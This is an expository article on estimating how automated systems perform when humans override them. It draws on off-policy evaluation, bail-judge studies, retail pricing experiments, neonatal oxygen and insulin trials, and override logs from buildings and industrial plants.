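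Computer scientists study the same problem as off-policy evaluation. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the thesis *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) defines the task as estimating the expected outcome under a target policy from data logged under a different policy, called the behaviour policy. The basic estimator multiplies each outcome by the probability of the logged action under the target policy, divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. In the fleet's log, the behaviour policy is the automation and the driver together, and the target policy is the automation alone. The target policy never includes an override, so the weights are the same as before: zero for every overridden situation and 1/e(X) for every other.

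Off-policy evaluation is easiest when the owner of a system chooses the probabilities of its actions. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) works out how a firm should randomise its recommendations to make later estimates more precise while keeping the recommendations good. A fleet manager can't set the probability that a frightened driver will brake, so they have to estimate it.

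*Gated Decoupled Compositional Bandits* (2026) considers a person who approves each action before it takes effect. Its theorem is that logged data can be used to start up a learning system without reweighting, provided the approval rule stays the same. This may suit a company that intends to keep the approver, but it doesn't estimate how the automation would perform alone. Bainbridge's argument also gives reason to doubt that a human approver's habits stay fixed.

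These methods appear to have been applied very rarely to people taking over from automated vehicles, even in 2025 and 2026. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025), a study of safety drivers who override remote drivers, notes that related research often focuses on the frequency of disengagements, the driving conditions that contribute to them and the underlying technical failures. Wang and Zhou assembled some of what a weighted analysis would need. They compared episodes in which the driver took over while an assisted car was closing on another vehicle with episodes from the same drives, at similar starting speeds, in which the system stayed on. They used the comparison to study what precedes a takeover, not to estimate how the systems would have performed alone. About two-thirds of their recordings come from factory-fitted systems, and the researchers could not see which vehicle those systems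 had selected to follow, so an analyst can't tell from these recordings whether the system had registered the car that worried the driver.

### Cues that the log doesn't contain

Suppose the fleet's drivers used cues that the log doesn't record to pick out the worst situations in rain. Under the automation, 15% of the 1,200 rainy situations they took over would have ended in harm, compared with 5% of the 800 they left to it. The automation alone would then have caused 260 harms, or 2.6% of all situations: 40 in dry weather, 40 in the rainy situations left to it and 180 in those the drivers took over.

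The log is the same as before, so stratification, weighting and the doubly robust estimator all still give 1.4%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1% to 1.7% and excludes the true rate. A longer log would narrow the interval but would not correct the estimate.

A sensitivity analysis gives the result under a range of assumptions about the hidden cues. Let r be the automation's harm rate in the rainy situations that drivers overrode, divided by its rate in the rainy situations they left alone. If drivers' decisions to override in dry weather depended only on recorded features, the automation alone would cause a total of 80 + 60r harms.

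| Ratio r in rain | Harms the automation would have caused in the 1,200 rainy overrides | Automation-alone harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 60 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 120 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 180 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 300 | 3.8% |
| 20 | 1,200 | 12.8% |

The row for r = 1 gives the weighted estimate, and the row for r = 3 gives the true rate in this example. A company that needs a rate below 1.5% can claim it only if r is less than about 1.17, which would require drivers to have noticed very little that the log missed. Before the analyst adjusted for weather, the same claim seemed to hold as long as overridden situations were less than 3.9 times as dangerous as the rest. Rain alone makes them about 3.4 times as dangerous, which accounts for most of that apparent margin.

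Reviewing the rainy overrides first would help engineers most in narrowing the range, because the total would rise by only 8 harms if drivers had picked out situations three times as dangerous in dry weather too. The calculation is harder with many recorded features, and Rambachan and colleagues provide machine-learning estimators for bounds that allow for unrecorded reasons for overriding.

### Quick and slow interveners

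Supervisors differ in when they take over, so one supervisor's record can reveal how the automation performs in some situations where another would have intervened. This approach follows research on bail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares judges with an algorithm that predicts what defendants will do if released. The comparison faces the selective labels problem, and a judge might also have known something the data left out, such as gang membership.

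Kleinberg and colleagues were able to deal with this because defendants were assigned to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. They used the algorithm to choose additional defendants to jail from among those whom lenient judges had released, then compared the results with those of stricter judges. Because the lenient judges had released these defendants, the researchers could observe every outcome they needed for the comparison.

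A fleet can use the same idea if drivers are matched with cars at random. In the earlier example, patient drivers overrode 10% of their 5,000 situations and saw 50 harms in the rest, while cautious drivers overrode 30% of theirs and saw 26. Suppose cautious drivers would override everything that patient drivers would, plus some other situations. Patient drivers then left the automation in control in 1,000 situations that cautious drivers would have taken over, and those situations account for the 24 extra harms. The automation's harm rate was 2.4% in those situations and 0.74% in the ones both groups would leave alone, so the cautious drivers' extra overrides fell on situations about three times as dangerous for the automation.

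That still leaves the 10% of situations in which even patient drivers took over. If those were at least as dangerous as the 1,000, the automation-alone rate is at least 1.24%. The rate would be 1.4% if 4% of them would have ended in harm without a takeover, and 2.6% if 16% would have. To observe how they would have ended, the fleet would need a driver who almost never intervenes, and putting such a driver in a test car would be reckless.

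The calculation needs several assumptions:

- **Similar situations.** A rota that sends experienced drivers into the city centre would make the two groups incomparable. Drawing lots each morning would solve this at little cost, and every driver would still be free to take over.
- **No other influence on the automation.** A patient driver who also chooses a higher cruising speed, or hands back control in worse positions, changes the harm rate in ways that have nothing to do with leaving the automation alone.
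- **A consistent order of caution.** If patient drivers take over for motorcycles that cautious drivers ignore, the difference of 24 harms mixes two sets of situations and no longer gives a rate for either.
- **A large enough difference.** Two drivers who intervene equally often reveal almost nothing about each other's overrides.

Drivers probably vary a great deal. Wang and Zhou cite an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when the situation wasn't critical. Statisticians call a source of variation like this an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes the decision without otherwise affecting the outcome. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) uses variation between decision-makers to train a prediction model, since an outcome hidden by one person's decision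 might have been observed under another's.

Evaluators can use a similar design to grade the supervisors. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation, and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. They described most of the judges' overrides as no better than random. The percentage is unlikely to be the same for safety drivers, who can see the hazard in front of them, but the result is a reason not to assume that supervisors are using good information just because they have information the log lacks.

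### Experiments that block overrides

Some retailers have randomised whether an override takes effect. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes an experiment at a company that sells replacement car parts. The company's software recommended removing certain products from certain stores, and its merchants could override the recommendation and keep them. For each of 4,397 products, the company followed the software in about 15% of the stores, chosen at random, whatever the merchants wanted, and followed the merchants in the rest.

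The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They increased profit for products in the growth stage of their life cycle and reduced it for mature and declining products. Perhaps past sales are a poor guide to a product whose sales are still rising, and the merchants had information about demand that the software lacked. The evidence for the difference between growing products and the others is stronger than the evidence for the average effect. The difference was statistically significant at the 1% level in all of Kesavan and Kushwaha's robustness checks, while the average effect was significant only at the 10% level in most of them.

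*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and managers can replace these with a deeper discount that is the same in every country. To limit the commercial risk, the first experiment covered only the half of the managers' changes that a forecast ranked as worst. It included 32,897 products and ran for 15 days without the managers' knowledge. Blocking their changes raised prices by 30% and cut revenue by 60%, but increased profit by 237%.

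The second experiment covered the whole range of products in eight countries for 13 days. Among products whose prices managers wanted to change, blocking the changes cut revenue by 38% but had no significant effect on profit overall. Blocking the half of the changes that the forecast ranked higher reduced profit, while blocking the lower half seemed to increase it, though not by a statistically significant amount. If the company had stopped after the first experiment, it might have concluded that its managers' price changes were unhelpful. Both experiments were too short to show what happens to unsold clothes at the end of a season.

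The managers kept proposing price changes while the experiment blocked some of them. The researchers could therefore see how the algorithm's prices performed when a manager would have overridden them. In the fleet example, this would mean observing q, the automation's harm rate in overridden situations. The researchers did not need to assume anything about the managers' reasons, because chance alone determined which changes were blocked.

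Even with randomisation, blocking an override on one product can affect others. A discount on one coat can take sales from another, so Huelden and colleagues assigned each group of similar products to the same condition. The pricing algorithm also appeared to lower other prices slightly to compensate for the higher prices of the blocked products. Blocking an override in one place may likewise change an automated controller's behaviour elsewhere, so an evaluator would have to assign whole buildings or whole trips to limit the problem.

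### Changing what the supervisor sees

An experimenter can also change what prompts people to intervene while leaving them free to do so. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) tested a visual alert on 24 people who played remote operators. Each person watched videos from simulated fleets of three, five, seven and nine automated vehicles in four 15-minute trials. They had to notice when a vehicle was stuck and assign it to another operator, who would in theory take over.

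A coloured border around each video normally turned amber after the vehicle had been stationary for 10 seconds. In each trial, the researchers kept the border from changing during one vehicle's last stop. Half of these stops were meant to require an intervention, for example because the vehicle had failed to move after a light turned green, and the other half were not. The researchers expected people to miss more problems without the alert.

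Participants intervened more often without the alert, both when help was needed (p = 0.004) and when it wasn't (p = 0.002). The alert therefore reduced unnecessary interventions, but it also seems to have discouraged some useful ones. Bogg and Birrell suggest that the amber border reassured people that the vehicle had detected the delay. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely people were to intervene (a correlation of 0.83). Stops to let passengers in or out accounted for 53.7% of unnecessary interventions.

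The stop without an alert always came last for that vehicle, so fatigue or growing impatience could explain part of the difference. The experiment is also small, and each participant saw only four such stops, two of each type. The vehicles' text messages mattered more than the border. People intervened 92% of the time when the vehicle asked for help, and held back 94% of the time when it didn't. The vehicles were recordings and an intervention couldn't change what happened next, so the study measures people's decisions but not their effect on safety.

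The design could still be useful for evaluating automation. If a fleet randomly varied the timing of an alert, some operators would intervene sooner than others, without the fleet having to choose different people or forbid anyone to act. The timing would serve as the instrumental variable, and the evaluator could see how the automation performed in situations where a person would have intervened after an early alert but not after a late one. This would work only if the alert went to the operator alone and didn't affect the vehicle's behaviour.

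### When blocking is too dangerous

If a retailer blocks a good override, it loses some money, but blocking a safety driver's brake pedal could kill someone. Suppose the fleet's true automation-alone rate is 2.6%. The automation would then have caused 184 harms in the 2,000 situations that drivers took over, whereas only 10 harms followed the overrides. Blocking a random half of the overrides would add 87 harms on average. In California, such an experiment would also prevent safety drivers from doing what state rules require.

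A fleet could follow Zalando's first experiment and block only overrides that seem almost certainly unnecessary, such as taking the wheel on an empty road. That might show how many of those overrides were unnecessary, but it would give no evidence about the rainy situations that the estimate depends on.

On a closed track, engineers can stage a hazard with a soft dummy in place of a cyclist and let the automation continue. Detecting a large difference doesn't take many runs. In 200 runs, an automation that fails 5% of the time would hit the dummy about 10 times, and one that fails 15% of the time about 30 times. Staging the right situations is harder. If drivers on the road reacted to cues that nobody recorded, engineers can't be sure of reproducing them. Engineers also need to know how often each staged situation occurs in traffic. According to Wang and Zhou, existing test-track studies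 of how drivers respond to takeover requests are small and scripted, and the risks and system behaviour in driving simulators differ from those on real roads.

Delaying a takeover reveals a little more of what the automation would have done. If the car begins to brake during an extra half-second, the driver's intervention may have been unnecessary, but if it doesn't, the evaluator learns only that it hadn't braked yet. The delay also leaves the driver less time to intervene successfully, so test drivers could reasonably wait only where there was plenty of room, which is where an override is least likely to matter.

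Buildings allow much longer delays. If an operator wants to start a second chiller because the offices are getting warm, an evaluator can randomly choose between starting it now and waiting 20 minutes, ending the wait early if the temperature reaches a set limit. The occupants may be uncomfortable for a while, but the evaluator can see from the log whether the controls would have caught up by themselves.

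## Clinical trials of automated medical devices

Zalando's experiments randomised whether a manager's override took effect. Medical researchers usually randomise the controller instead, assigning some patients, or some periods of a patient's care, to automatic control and the rest to manual control. Staff can still change the settings whenever they think it necessary, so researchers can run such a trial even where a wrong setting could kill a patient.

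Randomisation makes the two groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences, so an evaluator can attribute a clear difference in outcomes to the assignment. Because both groups have staff, however, the trial compares staff who have the automation with staff who don't. This shows how adding the automation changes overall performance, but not how the automation would perform alone.

### Automatic oxygen control for preterm infants

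Most babies born before 28 weeks of pregnancy need extra oxygen, but too little or too much is dangerous. *Statistical analysis plan for the FiO2-C trial* (König, Stauch and colleagues, 2024) summarises an international group of trials that compared two targets for oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. The results suggested that a target of 91–95% led to fewer deaths than one of 85–89%, but to more cases of severe retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Preterm babies breathe irregularly, so their saturation swings, and nurses can't adjust the oxygen often enough to keep up. According to the review *Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, studies have found saturation within the target range only 16% to 64% of the time.

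*Future perspectives of heart rate and oxygenation monitoring* describes how an automatic controller adjusts an infant's oxygen. A sensor on the skin sends saturation readings to the ventilator, where software raises the fraction of oxygen in the gas the infant breathes when saturation is too low and reduces it when saturation is too high. A nurse can also change the oxygen by hand, which is an override if automatic control is running.

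Many of the trials have a crossover design, in which each infant spends one period under each kind of control, in random order. *Frequency and duration of extreme hypoxemic and hyperoxemic episodes* considered trials with periods of 12 or 24 hours. Comparing each infant with itself removes differences between infants, so a small trial can detect a modest effect. The design suits saturation, which responds quickly to a change in oxygen, but it can't show whether automatic control prevents retinopathy, which develops over weeks.

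In an early multicentre trial by Claure and colleagues (2011), ventilated preterm infants spent 40% of the time in the target oxygen saturation range under automatic control and 32% under manual control, according to the systematic review *Compliance in oxygen saturation targeting in preterm infants*. In a later trial with 34 infants, described in *Reducing Brain Injury of Preterm Infants in the Delivery Room*, the median time in range was 71.2% when staff had an automatic controller and 61.4% when they didn't. Staff made a median of 52 manual adjustments in 24 hours with the controller and 77 without it.

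Those two numbers measure different things. Under manual control, adjustments are how the infant gets the right amount of oxygen. With the controller running, each of the 52 adjustments is an override, and staff made about two an hour. The 71.2% is therefore a joint result of the controller and the staff. *Closed‐loop automated oxygen control in late preterm and term, ventilated infants* reports a trial in more mature babies, where staff made a median of 10.5 adjustments under manual control and a median of zero under automatic control, where the maximum was one. The joint result in that trial should be close to what the controller would achieve alone, at least for babies of that age on similar days.

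Time in range is also an incomplete measure of a controller because it does not distinguish between low and high oxygen, which carry different dangers. In most of the studies covered by the systematic review, automation reduced the time above the range but increased the time below it.

The result also depends on what staff do under manual control. *Advances in respiratory support for high risk newborn infants* notes that staff often tolerate oxygen saturation well above the intended range to prevent dips. A controller that follows the stated target will score higher than staff on time in range, even if their caution is good for some infants.

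### The FiO2-C trial

Researchers needed a much longer and larger trial to test whether better control of saturation leads to healthier infants. In *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes*, Franz, Maiwald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,082 infants born before 28 weeks to routine manual control, either alone or with automatic control added. The infants were in 32 intensive care units in China, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK. Treatment was to continue until about 32 weeks after the start of the pregnancy, so many infants would be treated for weeks. Staff could see which group an infant was in, but the eye examiners did not know.

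The main outcome, death or a serious complication (retinopathy, chronic lung disease or a severe bowel disease), occurred in 206 of 534 infants with automatic control (39%) and 222 of 538 with manual control (41%). The odds ratio was 0.90, with a 97.5% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.24, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Franz and colleagues concluded that automatic control did not improve clinical outcomes, but that long-term use to reduce staff workload might be considered safe. They also reported four serious incidents involving the software, none of which appeared to harm an infant, and recommended testing the algorithms before routine use.

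The trial can't rule out a useful benefit. König and colleagues had planned to enroll 2,340 infants to detect a 12.5% relative reduction in the main outcome, from 50% to 44%. That reduction corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.8, well inside the interval. Recruitment was too slow, and they calculated that a trial of about 1,000 infants would have only a 38% chance of detecting the reduction. The other main outcome is death or impaired development at two years of age, corrected for early birth. The ctis.eu registry entry, *A trial funded by the German Federal Ministry for Education and Research*, gives 25 June 2026 as the end of the trial.

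The small difference has several possible explanations besides chance. Better saturation may matter less to these complications than the researchers assumed. Staff in the manual group may have controlled oxygen unusually well because they were in a trial, a possibility that König and colleagues planned to examine by comparing hospitals. Or staff may have overridden or switched off the automation so often that the two groups received similar care.

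### As-assigned and as-run analysis

The main analysis of the FiO2-C trial is by intention to treat. It counts each infant in their randomly assigned group, even if staff switched off the automation, rather than looking only at infants who actually had automatic control. The 39% therefore reflects any manual changes staff made to the oxygen. This is the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to buy the controllers, because its own staff will override them too.

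König and colleagues also planned a per-protocol analysis that excludes infants in the automatic group who had automatic control for less than 80% of the scheduled time, and infants in the manual group who had it for more than 96 hours. An as-run analysis goes further and drops the individual periods when staff had taken over.

Excluding the periods when staff override the automation loses the protection of randomisation, because staff don't choose at random when to take over. Suppose an infant has four bad hours a day, and saturation is in range for 20% of those hours and 70% of the other 20 hours, whichever controller is used. The infant is then in range 62% of the time under both. If nurses take over from the automation in the four bad hours and the analyst drops those hours, automatic control scores 70%. Manual control still scores 62%, because its bad hours are kept. The automation appears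 to add eight percentage points even though it made no difference. The difference in the trial by Claure and colleagues was also eight points.

Excluding an infant's entire record from the analysis causes the same error. Imagine a trial with 500 infants in each group and a controller that has no effect on outcomes. Each group includes 100 infants so unstable that staff would take over from automatic control for more than a fifth of the time. Of these 100, 80 die or have a serious complication, compared with 120 of the other 400. When infants are analyzed as assigned, both groups have 200 bad outcomes among 500 infants, or 40%. A per-protocol analysis removes the 100 unstable infants from the automatic group, leaving 120 bad outcomes among 400, or 30%. It can't remove their counterparts from the manual group, because nobody there had automation to switch off. The manual group's rate therefore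 stays at 40%, and the controller appears to prevent a quarter of bad outcomes.

Statisticians can sometimes recover a fair comparison. König and colleagues planned to estimate the complier average causal effect, the effect on infants who would receive automatic control as intended if assigned to it. In the imaginary trial, the analyst assumes that assignment made no difference to the 100 unstable infants, and therefore that 80 of their 100 counterparts in the manual group also had bad outcomes. Removing those counterparts leaves 120 bad outcomes among 400 infants in the manual group, the same as among the infants who stayed on automatic control, so the false benefit disappears.

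The method generally divides the as-assigned difference by the share of infants who received the treatment as intended. The FiO2-C difference was 2.7 percentage points. If 80% of infants had received automatic control as intended, the estimated benefit among them would be 3.4 points, and the confidence interval would be wider by the same proportion. The method's weakness is that it counts all other infants as untreated, even one who had automatic control for 75% of the scheduled time. König and colleagues therefore planned to repeat the calculation with different definitions of compliance.

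Measuring time in automatic mode can also miss overrides. *Continuous application of closed loop FiO2 control* describes 25 extremely preterm infants who had automatic control for 98% of a seven-week period. That percentage doesn't show how often staff changed the oxygen while the controller was running.

### Five strategies for handling overrides

Drug trials face the same choice when patients stop taking a drug or start another one. The *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, usually known as E9(R1), is an international guideline on how to make it. It was adopted in 2019 by ICH, the council through which drug regulators and manufacturers agree on common standards. The guideline calls such changes intercurrent events and sets out five strategies for handling them. Each strategy defines a different estimand, so researchers should choose among them before they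 see the results.

Analysts can treat an override as an intercurrent event. The table applies each strategy for handling such events to the imaginary trial, where "takeover" means that staff were in control for more than a fifth of the time.

| Strategy | Rule for overrides | Bad outcomes, automatic and manual groups |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Count every outcome as assigned, whatever staff did | 40% and 40% |
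| Hypothetical | Estimate what would have happened without takeovers | Between 24% and 44%, and 40% |
| Composite | Count a takeover as a bad outcome in itself | 44% and 40% |
| While on treatment | Count only what happened before the takeover | Depends on when each complication began |
| Principal stratum | Compare only infants whose treatment staff would leave to the automation | 30% and 30% |

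The treatment-policy strategy analyses infants as assigned and estimates the joint performance of humans and automation. The hypothetical strategy estimates how the automation would perform alone. The range for this second estimate is wide because randomising the controller doesn't show how the 100 unstable infants would have fared without the takeovers, so the evaluator still needs a method such as weighting or the g-formula.

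A composite outcome makes sense if an override is itself a failure, as it might be for a device that a hospital buys to save nurses' time. But it also counts needless overrides against the controller. In the imaginary trial, it gives manual control a built-in advantage, because staff in the manual group have no automation to override. A composite outcome is fairer for comparing two automatic controllers if the staff supervising them are equally cautious.

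While-on-treatment analysis ends a patient's follow-up when staff take over, which introduces informative censoring. It may suit a question about the first hours of use, but it is a poor choice for a disease that takes weeks to appear. An as-run analysis that resumes when staff hand back control also has the problem of carry-over from the period of manual control.

The principal-stratum strategy, which is the basis of the complier effect, could help a hospital decide which infants to leave largely to the software, if staff can recognise them in advance. Nobody can observe which infants these are in the manual group.

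Whichever strategy researchers choose, readers need to know how often staff intervened. According to ECA's *ICH E9 Addendum adopted*, a summary of the guideline, trial reports should give the number and timing of each kind of intercurrent event in each group. An oxygen trial would then list manual adjustments and exits from automatic mode separately, since an infant may have many of one and none of the other.

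### Insulin delivery and the user's part

In automated insulin delivery, the patient usually supervises the system. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, and software adjusts the flow of insulin from a pump. Most commercial systems are hybrids, which supply background insulin automatically but rely on the user to announce meals. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a systematic review, notes that people often misjudge the carbohydrate in a meal or forget to enter it, which worsens their glucose control after eating.

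Users of a hybrid insulin system are meant to announce meals, but they can also override the system by giving themselves extra insulin or leaving automatic mode. The usual measure, time in range, is the share of time with glucose between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/l. It reflects the user's arithmetic and attention as well as the algorithm, so two people with the same pump could have very different results because one of them counts carbohydrates more carefully. An evaluator who wants to measure the performance of the automation alone must therefore say whether "alone" still includes meal announcements.

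Researchers can remove much of users' influence on an automated insulin system by telling them not to announce meals. *Fully closed-loop systems*, an article on open-source insulin software, describes a randomised crossover trial called Pancreas4ALL, which tested this with 16 adolescents at a residential camp. Each spent three days entering the amount of carbohydrate in each meal, three days announcing meals without an exact amount and three days announcing nothing. They used a locked version of the software, which presumably limited their ability to change its settings.

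Average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% in all three modes, with no notable differences. The software was in control 95% of the time. This design estimates what the user's announcements add, which a comparison with manual treatment does not, and in this trial they seem to have added little. But the trial was too small to detect a moderate difference, and three days at a camp are a poor guide to months of ordinary meals at home. *The CRUMB study* (Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto et al., 2026) applied the idea to a single meal in a randomised crossover pilot of unannounced breakfasts, also with adolescents. Limiting the test to one meal exposes the patient to less risk if the algorithm performs badly.

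Other trials compare a fully automated system with conventional treatment. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, a review, describes one in which 26 adults on dialysis spent 20 days with each. Their glucose was in the target range 52.8% of the time with the automated system and 37.7% with conventional treatment, a difference of 15.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.0 to 22.2).

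One participant had an episode of severe low glucose during the automated period, while the algorithm was not operating. An as-assigned analysis counts the episode against the automated system, and an as-run analysis leaves it out. If the algorithm was off because of a technical fault, patients who use the system at home will face the same risk, so the episode belongs in its safety record. The episode alone does not show that the algorithm set a dangerous dose. Insulin keeps acting for hours after the pump delivers it, so an investigator would have to check what the algorithm had delivered before it stopped.

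### What the FDA asks manufacturers to record

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates both kinds of device. Its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) is non-binding guidance for manufacturers of devices that measure something in a patient's body and adjust treatment automatically. The guidance recommends that nothing hinder the user from safely taking over when a device detects a fault and enters a fallback mode. If the instructions rely on users to recognise a danger and intervene, the manufacturer should supply test results showing that users can do this well enough to control the risk.

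The FDA advises manufacturers to consider logging every change of mode, every input to the user interface and the "number of clinician interventions". If the entries were timestamped, an evaluator could use the log for both as-assigned and as-run analyses. The list does not include the clinician's reason for intervening, which may be something the device does not measure, such as an infant's colour or breathing.

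The guidance also states that when automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime, so that it can stay within its safety limits. Without a record of a manual injection, an insulin pump could deliver a second dose on top of it. The same information would help an evaluator separate the effects of the user's treatment from those of the algorithm.

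Bainbridge's warning that controllers can hide a growing fault also applies to medical devices. The FDA notes that a device can keep a reading stable by changing the treatment while the patient deteriorates, so the alarm that would have alerted staff never sounds. Similarly, *Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* warns that a controller that keeps increasing the oxygen supply may delay more urgent treatment. The log would then show no overrides and a normal saturation reading, which would look like good performance. Recording the oxygen supplied as well as the saturation would reveal the problem.

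The FDA recommends that manufacturers who run clinical studies collect data on how users respond in realistic conditions, including when faults occur. But it gives no specific advice on designing those studies, because the devices and their risks vary so much. It encourages manufacturers to discuss their plans with the agency, so the estimand has to be chosen separately for each device.

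## Trials and operating records in buildings and industrial plants

Researchers in hospital trials randomly assign patients to the automation, but in most buildings and factories nobody assigns controllers at random. Evaluators there work from energy bills, control logs and operators' recollections. Some researchers have run trials by switching a building back and forth between two controllers. Staff can intervene in those trials too, and the result can depend heavily on how the researchers count the hours when staff intervened.

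### Overrides and savings in 20 buildings

*Performance of Energy Management Systems* (Wheeler, 1994) compares the energy bills of 20 buildings before and after the owners installed computer-based controls for heating and cooling. Adjusted for weather, energy use fell by 12.7% on average, with results ranging from a 29% decrease to a 10% increase. Wheeler reports higher savings where operators adjusted or overrode the controls less.

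Operators described their own habits in telephone interviews of about half an hour. The paper gives no savings figures for buildings with many or few overrides, but it does report that, of the nine buildings that weren't schools, the four whose operators seldom or never changed setpoints saved 24%. That implies about 12% for the other five. But operators in ten of the eleven schools also left the setpoints alone, and the schools saved only 8.7% on average. Wheeler warns that the small sample limits the strength of the conclusions.

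Even in a much larger sample, a link between overrides and low savings wouldn't show that overrides waste energy, because something else could cause both. A badly programmed schedule may leave people cold on Monday morning, so staff override it, and may also heat empty rooms at the weekend. The schedule then causes both the overrides and the high bill. How a building is used also matters. If a hall hosts evening events, someone has to keep the heating on past its usual hours, but the events would need that energy even if the heating had been scheduled for them. Among Wheeler's non-school buildings, those with little after-hours use saved 22% and the others 14%. Operators differ as well. Schools that kept records of their energy use saved three times as much as schools that didn't, and staff who watch the bills may also be quicker to release an old override.

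An override can still make an existing fault worse. Granderson, Velmurugan and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating the Next Generation of Analytics Software*, describe a chilled-water valve that was fully open one August afternoon, yet the air it was meant to cool was still too warm. An override then held the valve partly open, and temperature control worsened. The next morning, software identified the override and an operator approved its release, after which the valve opened fully and the air became cooler. An analyst who compared the overridden hours with an ordinary afternoon would attribute all of the extra warmth to the override, although the air was already too warm before it began. Granderson and colleagues note that staff often use overrides for troubleshooting or as a temporary remedy, so a fault will often precede an override.

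Building logs can make overrides easier to find. Many controls communicate through BACnet, a standard that keeps a ranked list of commands for a control signal and applies the highest-ranked one. Software can read this list to detect a manual override and flag one that has lasted too long, but the analyst still has to find out who or what issued the command. Granderson and colleagues describe a test in which software overrode the dampers of nine ventilation units, moving them to fully open, fully closed and half open to check that they worked. An analyst who counted those commands as human interventions would overestimate how much help the controls needed.

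### Time in automatic mode and counts of manual changes

A refinery or chemical plant may have thousands of control loops, each with a sensor, a controller and usually a valve. An operator who distrusts a controller can switch its loop to manual and position the valve directly. Engineers therefore treat the share of time that a loop spends in its intended mode, usually automatic, as a sign of how well the controller is working. *Why Are Control Loops Operated in Manual Mode?*, an article from Control Station, which sells monitoring software, calls this measure "percent time in normal".

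Engineers also count operators' actions. Control Station's *When Operators Become the Controller* (2026) includes mode changes, setpoint changes in automatic mode and output changes in manual mode. Chemical Processing's *How Does Your Control System Measure Up?* adds alarm acknowledgements, which are a measure of the operator's workload but aren't overrides, because they don't change the controller's output.

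Time in automatic and the number of interventions can give opposite impressions. If an operator switches one loop to manual at the start of a 30-day month and leaves it there, the log contains one mode change and no time in automatic. If an operator takes over another loop 100 times for a minute each, the log contains 200 mode changes, but the loop spends 99.8% of the month in automatic. A third loop stays in automatic all month if the operator corrects it only by changing its setpoint.

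A high count suggests a problem, though not necessarily with the controller. Control Station lists poor tuning, sticking valves, noisy measurements and loops that disturb one another among the causes. Older estimates of the losses from manual control have the same problem. According to ISA, the International Society of Automation, a British report from 2001 identified the 30% of loops that plants ran in manual as a main source of losses, including 5–15% in excess energy use. But if a sticking valve led the operator to take over, switching back to automatic wouldn't recover the loss.

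A low count of overrides is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the controller works well or only that the plant had an easy month. AIChE's *Troubleshooting Process Control Problems* notes that operators may put loops in manual to deal with large disturbances, as ethylene plants commonly do when they swap the heaters that crack the feedstock. A loop that was in automatic 98% of the time could therefore have been in manual during the largest disturbances.

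Operators may also leave a poor controller alone because they are busy, haven't noticed the problem or have stopped expecting anything better. Desborough and Miller's *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, an older survey from the control-system maker Honeywell, reported that many installed controllers performed very poorly. A loop can also be in automatic without controlling anything. If a valve is too small for its job and is already fully open, the controller can't increase the flow. *Chemical Processing* recommends recording how long each valve spends fully open, which would reveal this.

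Rewards can distort the figures too. One contributor to *How can we improve PID control loop monitoring*, a set of answers from control engineers, suggests basing part of an engineer's annual bonus on the percentage of loops in normal operation. That would give the engineer a reason to keep loops in automatic whether or not they perform better there. Another contributor, Nicholas Sands, recommends combining the event log with the process measurements. For example, if an operator keeps a reactor's feed in manual and changes the output often, there is probably some benefit in fixing the loop. The combined record can show whether the process was steady before, during and after each intervention, but not what the controller would have done if the operator had waited.

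### The 2022 cooling trials

In trials published in 2022, Luo and colleagues compared a learned control program with the existing rules at two sites. One was a university chiller plant that cooled several campus buildings, and the other was a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, control alternated daily between the program and the rules for three months, so both ran in similar weather and on a similar mix of weekdays.

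The researchers discarded the first two hours of data after each handover to limit carry-over, which is about 8% of the record if control changes once a day. This should remove most of the effect of the previous controller's choice of chillers, since the site's constraints prevented the chillers from switching on and off more than once every two hours. Heat stored in walls and floors can take days to dissipate, so one controller's day may still have affected the next. The learned program managed the cooling plant and not the room temperatures, which may have kept this effect small.

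To adjust for the remaining differences, Luo and colleagues sorted the hours into groups by outdoor temperature and cooling load. They compared the two controllers within each group and averaged the differences, giving more weight to groups that covered more hours. The learned program used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It saved less when the weather was hot and the load was high, perhaps because there are few ways to run equipment that is close to its limit. The trial at one site also paused for part of August, which would have reduced the data from hot days.

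An appendix describes how control could return to the rules on a day assigned to the program. This happened automatically if the program broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce any permissible action. The researchers or Trane, the company that provided the building management system, could also switch the program off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable. Trane then had to switch it back on by hand. Only a manual shutdown is an override, but both manual and automatic returns to the rules would tend to occur when the program was having problems.

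The paper gives neither the number of exits nor the rule for scoring the hours that followed them. Those hours could have been counted under the program, counted under the rules, or left out of the analysis. The choice hardly matters if there were very few exits, but it could change the calculated savings a great deal if staff took over on many hot afternoons.

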